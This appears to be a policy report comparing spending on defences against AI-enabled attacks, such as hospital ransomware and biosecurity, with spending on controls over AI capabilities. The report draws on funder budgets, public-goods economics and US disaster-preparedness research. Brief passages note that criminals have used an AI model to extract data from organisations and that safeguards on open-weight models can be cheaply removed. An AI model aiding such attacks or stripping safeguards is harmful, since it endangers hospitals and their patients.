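# Funding for defences against AI-enabled attacks compared with controls on AI capabilities

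## Capability controls, hardened defences and who pays for them

In an AI-enabled attack, an AI model does part of the attacker's work, such as writing a deceptive email, finding a software flaw or explaining a step in a laboratory procedure. Governments, companies and charities can reduce the harm from such attacks in two ways. Capability controls limit what an AI model can do, who can use it, or who can build one. Defensive hardening makes a target harder to attack or quicker to recover, whatever tool the attacker uses.

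Export rules on advanced AI chips are a capability control, because they limit who can build a powerful model. Developers also control capabilities when they offer a model only to vetted customers, train it to refuse certain requests, or remove its knowledge of dangerous viruses. To harden defences, software companies patch flaws in their products, firms that make DNA to order can check each order for sequences from dangerous organisms, and health ministries can stockpile vaccines and antibiotics. A hospital with backup power can go on treating patients after an attack on the electricity grid, and a grid operator with spare equipment can restore the supply sooner.

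People who work on AI risk often say that hardening defences attracts less money than controlling capabilities. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that effort to reduce the risks of the most advanced systems goes mainly into controls, while effort on more modest systems already goes largely into adapting society to them. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge known investment in resilience to be small relative to the possible scale of the risks. They define resilience as a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm, and hardening is one way to build it. Neither work compares spending on hardening with spending on controls, so the claim about money needs a separate test.

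### One attack on a hospital, step by step

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's data and systems until the victim pays. Suppose a criminal group wants to use it against a mid-sized hospital and have an AI model do the skilled work.

The chain of events starts before the group has picked a target, when a company trains a model that can write convincing messages and find flaws in code. Capability controls can act directly at this point. The company can leave those abilities out, or a government can keep it from getting the necessary chips. Once the model exists, the company can withhold it, release it to a few customers first, filter users' requests, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Most of these controls don't work for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because its maker can no longer restrict its use and a small team can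 remove its safeguards cheaply.

Now the group asks the model for an email to a billing clerk that imitates one of the hospital's suppliers. A refusal by the model, or a monitoring system at the company, could still stop the attempt. If neither does, the outcome depends on the hospital. A mail filter may catch the message, or a trained clerk may distrust it. If the clerk types in a password, multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone) can make the stolen password useless. If the intruder gets in anyway, a segmented network can stop them from moving from the billing office's systems to those of the wards. If the ransomware reaches the patient records, the hospital needs offline backups and staff who have practised working on paper.

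The mail filter and the backups work just as well against a criminal who writes the emails without AI, whom a safeguard on the model can't stop. But the safeguard protects every hospital at once, while a hospital's backups protect only that hospital.

Criminals already work in roughly this way. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to extract data from 17 organisations in a month, some in healthcare, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cybercriminals weaponize AI agents against healthcare*. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (Coker, 2026) describes a September attack on a group of British schools in which the intruders combined human and AI work and took financial data. In a survey by the security firm Semperis, 84% of ransomware victims said that their attackers had used AI, according to CBS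 News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. That figure should be treated with some caution, because victims often have to infer what tools an intruder used and Semperis sells protection against intruders.

There is better evidence on the harm that attacks ultimately cause. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of attacks on hospitals to claims data from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. According to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), hospital volume fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Deaths rose by 34–38% among patients already in the hospital when the attack began.

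### Two ways of sorting the measures

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI model to the harm it causes into five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. "Capability-modifying" interventions act on development and diffusion. They call interventions at the later stages adaptation, which reduces harm without changing which AI capabilities exist or who has them. Adaptation can avoid a harmful use by making it harder or less attractive, for instance through a credible threat of prosecution. It can defend against the use so that it fails, as when a clerk spots a false email. Or it can remedy the harm, so that a successful intrusion does less damage.

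The paper's case for adaptation rests partly on cost. Two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. As prices fall, controls must cover ever smaller developers, which makes them hard to enforce and unwelcome. Safeguards also fail because users find ways round them, and thieves may steal a model. Restricting what a model knows about virology hampers students and vaccine researchers as well as would-be attackers. Controls are still useful, and the paper recommends releasing models in stages to give society time to adapt. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language account of the framework, compares adaptation to road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing, because of seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving.

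Bengio and colleagues sort measures by how they help a society deal with a shock. Some help it resist the shock by making it less likely or less severe beforehand. Others help it absorb the shock and keep essential services running, recover normal function afterwards, or adapt so that the next shock does less harm. For biological attacks, their examples are the screening of DNA orders (resist), contact tracing and early detection (absorb), stockpiles of medicines (recover) and stronger international rules on biosecurity (adapt). They use "adapt" only for the last of these functions, whereas the other work uses it for the whole effort.

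Applied to the hospital, the two sets of categories line up roughly as follows.

| Measure | Bernardi and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Police and courts that catch ransomware gangs | avoid | resist |
| Multi-factor authentication | defend | resist |
| Separate network segments | defend | absorb |
| Offline backups | remedy | recover |
| Reports of each attack, so that other hospitals can learn | none; informs all three | adapt |

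The boundaries between these categories depend on what counts as the "initial harm". Network segmentation is a remedy if the initial harm is the break-in, but a defence if it is the loss of patient records. Both frameworks also include measures other than hardening, such as prosecution and compensation, which reduce harm or spread its cost but do not make a hospital's computers harder to attack.

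It is much clearer how to sort the measures than how well they work. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how effective most of them are against AI-related harms, and noted that an AI tool that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. A country's preparedness is also hard to measure. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, gathered indicators for Australia, such as its readiness for health emergencies, but could not easily tell whether the result was adequate because there was no agreed ideal and no comparable score for other countries. Without such benchmarks, it is also hard to judge whether a defence is underfunded.

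### Why a worthwhile defence can go unpaid for

On 1 May 2021 ransomware hit a group of four hospitals in San Diego County and disrupted them for four weeks. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied two nearby emergency departments that were not attacked. Compared with the four weeks before, daily visits there rose by 15% and ambulance arrivals by 35%, the median wait for a treatment area went from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without seeing a clinician more than doubled. Stroke patients still got their scans as quickly as before. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, and visits were still about 10% above the earlier level in the month after the attacked hospitals recovered, so some of the rise may have been unrelated to the attack. The neighbouring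 departments were still strained, and the attacked group did not have to pay for it.

Economists call such a side effect on others an externality. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) uses the standard example of a factory that pollutes too much because it does not count the harm its smoke does to people living nearby. Likewise, someone who gets only part of the benefit of an activity will do too little of it. A hospital board weighing the price of better backups has no financial reason to consider the effect on waiting rooms at nearby hospitals.

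Anderson and Moore argue in *The Economics of Information Security* that systems are especially prone to fail when the people guarding them are not the people who suffer from the failure. Their example is card fraud. American banks generally had to refund customers who disputed a transaction, while British banks could usually insist that their machines were secure and the customer was mistaken or lying. British banks spent more on security but suffered more fraud, because their staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and grew careless.

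A public good is an extreme case of a beneficial externality. Nobody can be excluded from it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Each beneficiary therefore has a reason to let others pay, which is called free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that a beneficiary gets the good anyway if others produce it, and cannot bring it about alone if they do not. A hospital's own backups are mostly a private good with some benefit to its neighbours. Early warning of an epidemic and repairs to free software that thousands of hospitals run are much closer to pure public goods.

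Capability controls have the same problem. A developer that holds back a dangerous model loses the sales, while everyone shares the safety, including the customers of rivals that hold nothing back. So the theory of public goods gives no general reason to expect less money for hardening than for controls. It does help predict which measures will struggle to get enough support, based on how separate contributions combine.

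Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that individual contributions to a public good need not simply add up. With a weakest-link good, the least careful contributor sets everyone's level of protection. With a best-shot good, the best single contribution sets it, so one strong provider can protect everyone. Anderson and Moore illustrate the difference with a medieval city, whose safety depends on the laziest family if each family guards one stretch of the wall in a siege, and on the strongest knight if champions settle the war by single combat.

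Take three hospitals and a protective measure that is worth 4 to each of them, or 12 in all, if it succeeds.

| Kind of protection | Cost | What the hospitals do unaided | Net gain that the group misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot: one hospital can supply all three | 6, paid once | Nobody pays, since 6 is more than 4 | 6 |
| Weakest link, equal costs: all three must act | 3, 3 and 3 | All pay, if each trusts the others to | 0 |
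| Weakest link, unequal costs: all three must act | 1, 2 and 6 | One refuses, so the others have no reason to pay | 3 |

The best-shot good needs one funder to pay one provider. Hospitals with equal costs need assurance more than money, because each loses its 3 if another backs out. When their costs are unequal, a grant of slightly more than 2 secures the whole benefit if it goes to the hospital whose cost is 6, but achieves nothing if it goes to the hospital whose cost is 1.

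This agrees with Hirshleifer's result that undersupply tends to be milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern of free riding in experiments with people. But the milder result for weakest-link goods depends on the contributors being alike. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* showed that when their costs differ, the contributor with the least to gain relative to cost sets the level for everybody, and that such systems become less reliable as more members join. The milder result therefore fits hospitals poorly, because there are thousands of them with very unequal means. Controls on AI models have a similar weakness, since one capable developer that releases its model without safeguards can undo the restraint of the rest.

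Varian also adds an attacker to the model. Each side compares the cost of its effort with the value it places on success. If the ratio of cost to value is lower for the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the ratio is lower for the attacker, the defender has to spend all it can. A cheap and capable AI model lowers the attacker's cost. A capability control raises that cost again, while a subsidy for hardening lowers the defender's, so both shift the comparison in the defender's favour.

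### What "funding" can mean

When people say that a measure lacks funding, they may mean any of three things. The first is public or charitable spending, such as a grant that buys a hospital a backup system or the salaries of government staff who test AI models. The second is off-budget cost, which a government rule imposes on companies or users. A rule that every hospital must use multi-factor authentication costs the state almost nothing but costs the hospitals a good deal, and an export ban costs the chipmaker sales. The third is political attention, such as speeches, hearings and officials' time. Attention may lead to funding, but a subject can be discussed at summits for years without receiving any.

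Which approach looks more expensive can depend on what counts as funding. Capability controls work largely through rules, so they will look cheap in a count of public spending alone. Some hardening of defences also works through rules, and its cost is then hidden in hospital budgets or electricity bills.

Whether a particular defence gets its money, in any of these senses, depends on the answers to five questions.

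1. Who pays? For the hospital's backups it is the hospital, unless a government or a charity steps in.
2. Who benefits? Patients do, and so do the neighbouring emergency departments, which contributed nothing.
3. Who decides? Anderson and Moore note that hospital directors and insurers buy medical records systems, and that their interest in controlling costs is not the patients' interest in privacy.
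4. When does the benefit become visible? The backups show their worth only on the day of an attack, and a well-defended hospital may never have one to point to. A government can announce a restriction on AI models the day it signs it, although the attacks that the restriction prevents are just as hard to see.
5. Can the recipients put the money to use? A small hospital with no security staff may be unable to choose, install and maintain what a grant would buy.

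## How much is spent on each

Hardly any budgets list capability controls and hardening defences separately, and much of the money goes to neither. Testing the claim that controls attract more money therefore requires checking what each sum in each budget buys. For charities, the best starting points are Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), in which the largest charitable funder of AI safety reports on its own grants, and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which surveys thirteen funders and relies partly on estimates. For Britain, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the sums that the finance minister announced in October.

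| Budget | Capability controls | Hardening defences | Mixed, or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | no separate figure | over $150 million for biosecurity by September | over $1 billion expected for AI safety research, security and training |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round of 2026 | no separate figure | no separate figure | $63 million in all |
| OpenAI Foundation, resilience grants in preparation in June 2026 | none named | part of $130 million | the rest, for model safety and young people |
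| British government, AI package of October 2026 | none | £295 million (about $390 million) | £120 million (about $160 million) for testing and research on AI models |
| US government, fiscal year 2024 | $191 million for the export control bureau | $2.9 billion for the cybersecurity agency | no separate figure |
| Organisations worldwide, 2025 | no published figure | about $213 billion for information security | no separate figure |

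Some sums in the table cover one year, while others have no stated period. Money that a minister or foundation has announced may take years to reach recipients. The dollar equivalents use the exchange rate implied by Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), which reports a £600 million British package as $800 million.

### Charitable funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and slightly more than $351 million in August 2026 alone. Its biosecurity grants came to $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

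In 2024 and 2025, Coefficient Giving spent five to six dollars on AI safety for every dollar on biosecurity. Most AI safety grants do not pay for capability controls, so this ratio does not show that hardening is neglected relative to those controls. The biggest recent grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that does alignment research, the study of how to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years. One of its specialities, "AI control", concerns models that might themselves misbehave, and has little to do with what criminals can get a model to do for them. Epoch AI, which tests models and tracks the progress of the technology, will receive $68 million over three years. A further $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to bring leading mathematicians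 into AI safety.

Some of the AI safety total probably does support controls. Security grants may help developers to guard their models against theft, which limits who can use them, and a developer needs good tests to decide whether to hold a model back. Coefficient Giving also funds AI policy work, which probably includes grants to people who argue for restrictions, but it gives no figure for that. To match biosecurity, controls would have needed $30 million in 2024 and $65 million in 2025, or about 18% of the total in each year. If their share was lower, this funder spent more on biosecurity than on controls.

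Biosecurity funding has kept pace as the budget has grown, and both it and AI safety funding roughly doubled in 2025. If biosecurity grants continue at their current pace, they will reach about $220 million in 2026, more than three times the 2025 figure, while the AI safety total will have nearly tripled. Some of the biosecurity money may not be for hardening, and much of what biosecurity grants buy would help against natural epidemics as well as deliberate ones.

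Money may not be the main constraint in either field. Coefficient Giving says it is limited mainly by its staff's time, and that it has more promising projects than people to work on them. A defence can therefore go unbuilt because no organisation is able to build it, even when a funder is willing to pay.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closer to being a funder that prefers controls. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has paid for most of its grants since it began in 2019. According to Manifund, his priorities include restricting AI through certified data centres, speed limits, liability laws, committees with a veto and off-switches. The fund also supports other causes he favours, such as AI tools for healthcare and for human intelligence, and does not publish how much goes to each. It recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025 and $63 million in its main round of 2026. Tallinn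 is to pay $34 million of the 2026 round and Moskovitz $29 million. Even if the whole 2026 round had gone to restricting AI, it would have been less than half of what Coefficient Giving had by then committed to biosecurity.

Charities can buy protective masks or air filters directly, but they cannot license a data centre or ban an export, so their money for controls goes mostly to research and advocacy. A few million dollars spent on persuading a government may lead to a rule that costs industry billions. A comparison of grants alone misses this effect, which advocacy for defences could also have if it persuaded a government to buy a stockpile.

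Manifund's estimates for all thirteen funders add up to about $1.85 billion for AI safety in 2026, with some money counted twice because funders give through one another. Over half of the total comes from Coefficient Giving. Few of the others separate controls on AI capabilities from defences against attacks when they describe their priorities. For example, Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that plans to give up to $100 million this year, lists preventing AI misuse alongside AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. The survey covers only funders of AI safety, so it would leave out a foundation that pays for hospital security or disease surveillance without mentioning AI.

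### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme

The largest charitable pledge for resilience comes from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that made $7.6 million in grants in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* (2026). OpenAI's restructuring in the autumn of 2025 left the Foundation with shares in the company worth roughly $130 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (December 2025). The Foundation has pledged $25 billion to two programmes, one for life sciences and curing diseases and one for AI resilience, but has not said how much each will get or by when.

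The plans became a little more definite in 2026. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* in March, the Foundation's chair, Taylor, expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across all its work, which also covers jobs and community projects. The resilience programme then covered biosecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on children. In *Resilience in the age of AI* in June, the programme's head, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, added cyber defence as a fourth area and announced that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, with details to follow soon.

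Zaremba's model is how cities learned to live with fire, through hydrants, fire brigades and building codes. Two of the four areas, biosecurity and cybersecurity, fit that model and count as hardening. The biosecurity work is to favour measures that help against any pathogen, such as early outbreak detection, protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and medicines, though it also aims to keep dangerous materials and expertise from malicious people. The cyber work is to concentrate on organisations that matter to society but cannot afford strong security. The other two areas, research on model safety and on young people, may be valuable but don't make targets harder to attack. If the Foundation divided the $130 million evenly among the four areas, which is only a guess, about $65 million would go to hardening, the same as Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants in 2025.

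By the beginning of November, Manifund had found no published list of the resilience grants, and there was none among the ten latest items on the OpenAI Foundation's news page. Some of the work may have been announced separately. Teraz.sk's *OpenAI podporí výskum proti zneužitiu AI na výrobu biologických zbraní* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI would support research against the use of AI to make biological weapons. The Foundation appointed Dan Wattendorf as head of bio-resilience at the end of July, but in August it described the team as still small.

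Other parts of the Foundation have named their recipients. On 15 September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for open scientific datasets, part of the health half of the pledge. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) listed 163 American nonprofits that will share $50 million. In October, the Rockefeller Foundation (2026) announced a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to improve city services with AI.

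Inside Philanthropy, a news outlet, counted $815 million in announced commitments across all programmes by late September, according to Manifund. The Foundation had approved agreements for over $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million, a rapid increase for a charity that gave away $7.6 million two years earlier. Its $25 billion pledge is still a very poor guide to current spending on defences, because little of it has been paid out and outsiders cannot tell how much of those payments went to resilience.

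### Governments

The British package of October 2026 includes £295 million for defences against AI-enabled threats. The government will spend £165 million of this on biosecurity, with £100 million for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for disease surveillance and medicines. It will spend £60 million on a "National Cyber Shield" of AI agents that defend computer systems, and £70 million on a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

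The package also gives a further £120 million to the AI Security Institute, which tests new models and develops technical standards. The institute is hard to classify as a defence or a capability control, because it cannot forbid a release but its results can inform a developer's decision to restrict one. According to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), in April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with safety-testing access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic kept from general release because of its hacking ability. Even if the whole institute is counted as a capability control, hardening gets almost two and a half times as much from this package.

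The result is less clear when earlier funding is included. News Times put the government's backing for the institute at £360 million before the October announcement, so it may now have £480 million. AI-specific funding for hardening before October was much smaller. The institute itself awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each, up to £4 million in all, for projects that safeguard society's systems, according to Bengio and colleagues. TechRadar's *UK invites allies to combat the 'new AI arms race'* reported £8 million to start a laboratory for AI security research. Adding these to the October sums for hardening gives about £307 million, well short of the institute's total.

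But governments also harden defences without mentioning AI. In *Greater security delivered for the British people with record billion-pound investment* (2025), the British government announced £1 billion for a national biosecurity centre, which will renew run-down animal health laboratories at Weybridge in Surrey. Such laboratories can identify a new animal disease whether or not an AI model helped to make it. If that sum counts as spending on defences against AI-enabled attacks, hardening has far more funding than the institute. A smaller example is UK Defence Innovation's *Defending against biological threats*, a 2026 competition with up to £2 million for new ways to detect and respond to biological risks.

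These sums can't be treated as yearly budgets. In *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, Stan (2026) pointed out that the announcement gave no period for the laboratory's £100 million and named no director, site or starting date. The £200 million that OpenAI and Anthropic will add consists of computing credits, access to models and technical help, and includes no cash.

In the United States, the budget for controls is easier to find than the budget for defences because one agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, administers the rules on exports of advanced chips. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal year 2024, but that money covers licensing and enforcement for all the goods it controls, not just AI chips. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which works on defences, received about fifteen times as much that year, also for much more than AI.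 This comparison leaves out the costs of export controls that fall outside the government's budget.

The American counterpart of the British institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to News Times. Britain's £360 million covers several years, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If it is spread over five years, Britain still spends nine or ten times as much a year as the United States on testing models. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission, so its staff and running costs are mixed with the Commission's and hard to compare with those of a separate agency.

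Some American money for hardening comes from research budgets. The defence research agency DARPA pays for TRACTOR, a project to translate old software from the programming language C into Rust, which prevents a common kind of security flaw. A search for only grants labelled "AI resilience" would miss this spending.

### Companies

The research firm Gartner forecast in 2025 that organisations worldwide would spend about $213 billion on information security that year. Most of that spending counts as hardening. The thirteen charitable funders' expected grants for AI safety in 2026 come to less than 1% of the $213 billion.

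Nearly all of the $213 billion, though, protects the organisations that spend it. A bank that pays for better monitoring protects its own accounts. Other banks gain a little because criminals have one fewer network to attack from, or lose a little if the criminals move on to them. The total is therefore little reassurance to someone worried about a rural hospital or a small water company. Zaremba makes this distinction when explaining the Foundation's choice of cyber projects, saying that large firms can spend heavily on their own systems while others will struggle to put new defences in place fast enough.

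Companies do pay for some protection of others. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced on 3 September 2026, commits $1 billion to subsidised access to its cyber models, training and technical support for people who defend essential services. The nominal sum is almost seven times what Coefficient Giving had given to biosecurity by the same month, but much of it consists of OpenAI's own products, which may cost the company much less than $1 billion to supply. Part of the sum could also be ordinary marketing, since a hospital that gets used to one company's tools may go on to buy them. The same doubts apply to the British laboratory's credits and to the $250 million of computing power that Nvidia has promised over five years for British research on AI safety and security. A utility with nobody to operate the tools would benefit more from money to hire staff.

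There seems to be no published figure for what AI companies spend on safeguards, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have teams working on them. A full account would include those teams' salaries, the computing power for filters that check users' requests, and the sales lost when a company refuses a request or holds a model back. Users also lose out when a filter blocks legitimate work. Without these figures, nobody can say whether the industry spends more on safeguards or on protecting the public from attacks.

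### What the Safety Report's funding gap rests on

Bengio and colleagues describe a "funding gap" in resilience, and theirs is probably the most authoritative statement that it receives too little money. They attribute the gap to externalities, which also lead hospitals to spend too little on backups.

The evidence offered for the claim that capability controls are better funded than hardening is a comparison of known funding for hardening with investment in AI. Private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024, and OpenAI's Stargate project involves pledges of $500 billion for data centres over four years. Neither sum pays for capability controls, so the comparison supports only the claim that society spends much more on building AI than on preparing for it.

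Whether the listed funding looks small beside the 2024 investment figure depends on whether the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge is counted, since the pledge alone equals nearly three quarters of that figure. Little of it has been paid out, so leaving it out gives a better picture of early 2026. The rest of the list totals about $67 million: $50 million from OpenAI for AI literacy and other community purposes, $10 million from Anthropic for research on economic effects, the British seed grants, and a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI. The first two items, which make up $60 million of that total, do nothing to make a target harder to attack.

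They may well be right that known spending is small for the scale of the risks, but they do not put a figure on the risks, and a budget should depend on how much harm each extra dollar prevents. Ten million dollars could be enough for a measure that works. Their list also leaves out ordinary security spending. Since they published it in February 2026, the British package and OpenAI's $1 billion commitment have made the known total much larger, though it is still small next to Stargate.

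### A verdict for each budget

It is unproven that charities spend more on controlling AI capabilities than on defending against AI-enabled attacks. Coefficient Giving does so only if more than about a fifth of its AI safety money goes to controls. The large grants it has named make that look unlikely, though its policy grants could change the answer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund probably does spend more on controls, but it is too small to settle the question for charities as a whole. The OpenAI Foundation's plans favour defences, since they include two kinds of hardening and no capability controls, but most of its resilience grants have been promised and not yet made.

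The British package of October 2026 gives more money to defences against AI-enabled attacks than to controls on AI capabilities. Total British spending since the AI Security Institute began favours controls only if one counts the institute as a control and leaves out spending on hardening that does not mention AI. In the United States, agencies budget far more for defences, but controls may come out ahead once one adds the costs that export rules impose on companies.

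Companies spend far more on defences against AI-enabled attacks than on controls on AI capabilities, if spending on their own protection counts. If only protection for other people counts, there is a large pledge for defences, mostly in the donor's own products and services, and no published figure for controls.

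## Disaster preparedness in the United States

Budgets show how much money a defence gets but seldom why. Researchers have studied the reasons longest in American spending on floods, storms, earthquakes and fires, which has little to do with AI. The federal government can spend money before a disaster to reduce the damage, for instance on a levee or on training firefighters, or afterwards on compensation and rebuilding. The first kind is called preparedness spending, mitigation or prevention, and the second is called relief spending.

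From 1985 to 2004 the US government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of almost 16 to 1, according to Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They attribute part of the gap to voters, who reward presidents for relief but not for preparedness.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra combined three sets of records for the country's 3,141 counties and equivalent areas, leaving out Alaska, which does not report its election results by county. The first covered votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The second covered federal spending in each county, and they used its programme codes to separate relief (such as payments to farmers for lost crops) from preparedness (such as flood control and contingency plans for earthquakes). The third contained estimates of the damage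 to property and crops from every natural event that cost at least $50,000.

The statistical model related the vote share of the president's party in each county to relief, preparedness spending and damage over the three years before the election. Because counties differ in wealth, politics and exposure to storms, it compared each county with itself at other elections. It also allowed for anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

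Voters rewarded relief spending but not preparedness spending. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative, and the margin of error allowed for a reward at most about a sixth as large as that for the same proportional increase in relief. The result hardly changed when each election was dropped in turn, when controls for income and race were added, or when only money spent in the final year was counted.

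The main reason for caution is that presidents do not hand out relief at random. Counties received about 1.8% more for each extra percentage point of the vote they had previously given the president's party. The model controls for that earlier vote, but its estimates could still reverse cause and effect if presidents favoured places where their support was already growing.

Spending changed as the voting results would predict. Relief spending in the three years before an election rose from $5.00 per person before the 1988 vote to $68.18 before the 2004 vote, while preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53. Preparedness spending instead rose to $3.55 if one includes the grants to fire departments that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, but most of those grants were meant to prepare for terrorism. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told the researchers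 that relief grew because, after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics had attacked the government for failing the victims, not for failing to prepare.

### What a dollar of preparedness saves

Voters would be right to ignore preparedness spending if it did little good, so Healy and Malhotra estimated its value by checking whether counties that received more of it later suffered less damage.

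1. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles went with a 0.105% fall in damage in the following cycle.
2. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so 0.105% of it is about $49.4 million.
3. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% of it is $6.7 million.
4. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 saved for each extra dollar.

A levee keeps working for more than one election cycle. The calculation of later savings assumes that a project loses 6% of its effect each year and that the money could have earned 4% a year elsewhere. Each cycle's saving is therefore worth about two thirds of the one before. The savings start at roughly $5.00, $3.40 and $2.30 and total about $15 over all cycles.

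The margin of error around the $7.37 runs from about $1.60 to $13, so even the low end exceeds the cost. Other weaknesses are harder to quantify. A county often receives preparedness money after a terrible year and then has a milder one by chance, which makes the money look more effective than it was. Allowing for earlier damage cut the estimated effect by about a fifth, but some of this bias may remain. The calculation also applies the 0.105% saving to all damage in the country. Only 35% of the county records show any preparedness spending, and a 1% increase prevents no damage where spending is zero, so the true figure is probably lower. On the other hand, the damage figures leave out deaths and injuries.

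The $15 is also an average. Governments presumably do the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would save less than the last one. Healy and Malhotra acknowledge this when they calculate that another $1 per person for preparedness, $291 million in all, would leave the country about $4.07 billion better off.

Another widely quoted estimate, $6 saved for each $1, comes from the National Institute of Building Sciences, a nonprofit that Congress set up. Its researchers studied 23 years of federal mitigation grants, which paid for work such as buying out or raising houses on flood plains. They modelled the expected losses with and without each kind of work over its lifetime, including property damage, injuries, deaths and interrupted business, and divided the expected savings by the cost. They did not compare the damage that counties actually suffered.

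The $6 figure therefore depends on assumptions about how often floods and earthquakes will occur. It also depends heavily on the discount rate (the rate at which the model marks down future savings), because a raised house may stand for many decades. Agencies had already screened the projects for whether their benefits justified the cost, so the average is a poor guide to what a hastily chosen project would return. The Treasury doesn't get $6 back for each dollar it spends, because the savings go largely to households, insurers and local businesses, which is another example of the externality problem.

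Other estimates are higher or lower. A 2024 study funded by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the saving at $13, counting effects on the economy as well as damage and clean-up, according to Aoun Angueira (2026), in *FEMA complies with court order to resume major disaster preparedness grant program*. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of expert estimates from $4 to $15. The estimates count different costs and use different methods, so agreement on any one figure would mean little, but all of them put the savings well above the cost. They apply to hazards whose frequency people can estimate from past records, and may not carry over to AI-enabled attacks, because attackers can move on to a target with weaker defences.

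### Five possible reasons

Healy and Malhotra offer five possible explanations for why voters would ignore preparedness spending that saves several times its cost, and they tested four of them, at least in part.

| Mechanism | How it would work | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefits | Much relief reaches people as payments of their own, while a levee benefits everyone behind it | Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes; relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris won none |
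| Observability | Preparedness is hard to see, and reporters cover rescues | Large projects won no more votes than small ones; there were no data on news coverage |
| Attribution over time | A project may prove its worth only after the president who paid for it has left office | Projects begun and finished within one term won no votes either |
| Missing counterfactual | Nobody can see the damage that would have happened without the levee | No test |
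| Shortsightedness | Voters care more about benefits now than later | Spending in the year before the election had about the same effect as spending over three years |

They conclude that the evidence partly supports the collective benefits explanation and counts against attribution over time and shortsightedness. The tests of the last two are weaker than they look. A flood wall that a president starts and finishes in one term has no visible benefit until the river rises, which may happen under another president. Comparing one year with three shows whether voters forget old spending, but not how much they value protection they may need in ten years.

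The evidence for collective benefits is also incomplete, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals. The data therefore cannot show whether voters would reward a president who sent them a cheque to strengthen their roofs.

After a big enough disaster, voters can care a great deal about preparedness for a time. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Support was 67% in Los Angeles County, which most of the spending would not directly affect. Engineers had warned about California's levees before the hurricane, but large-scale action followed only after it.

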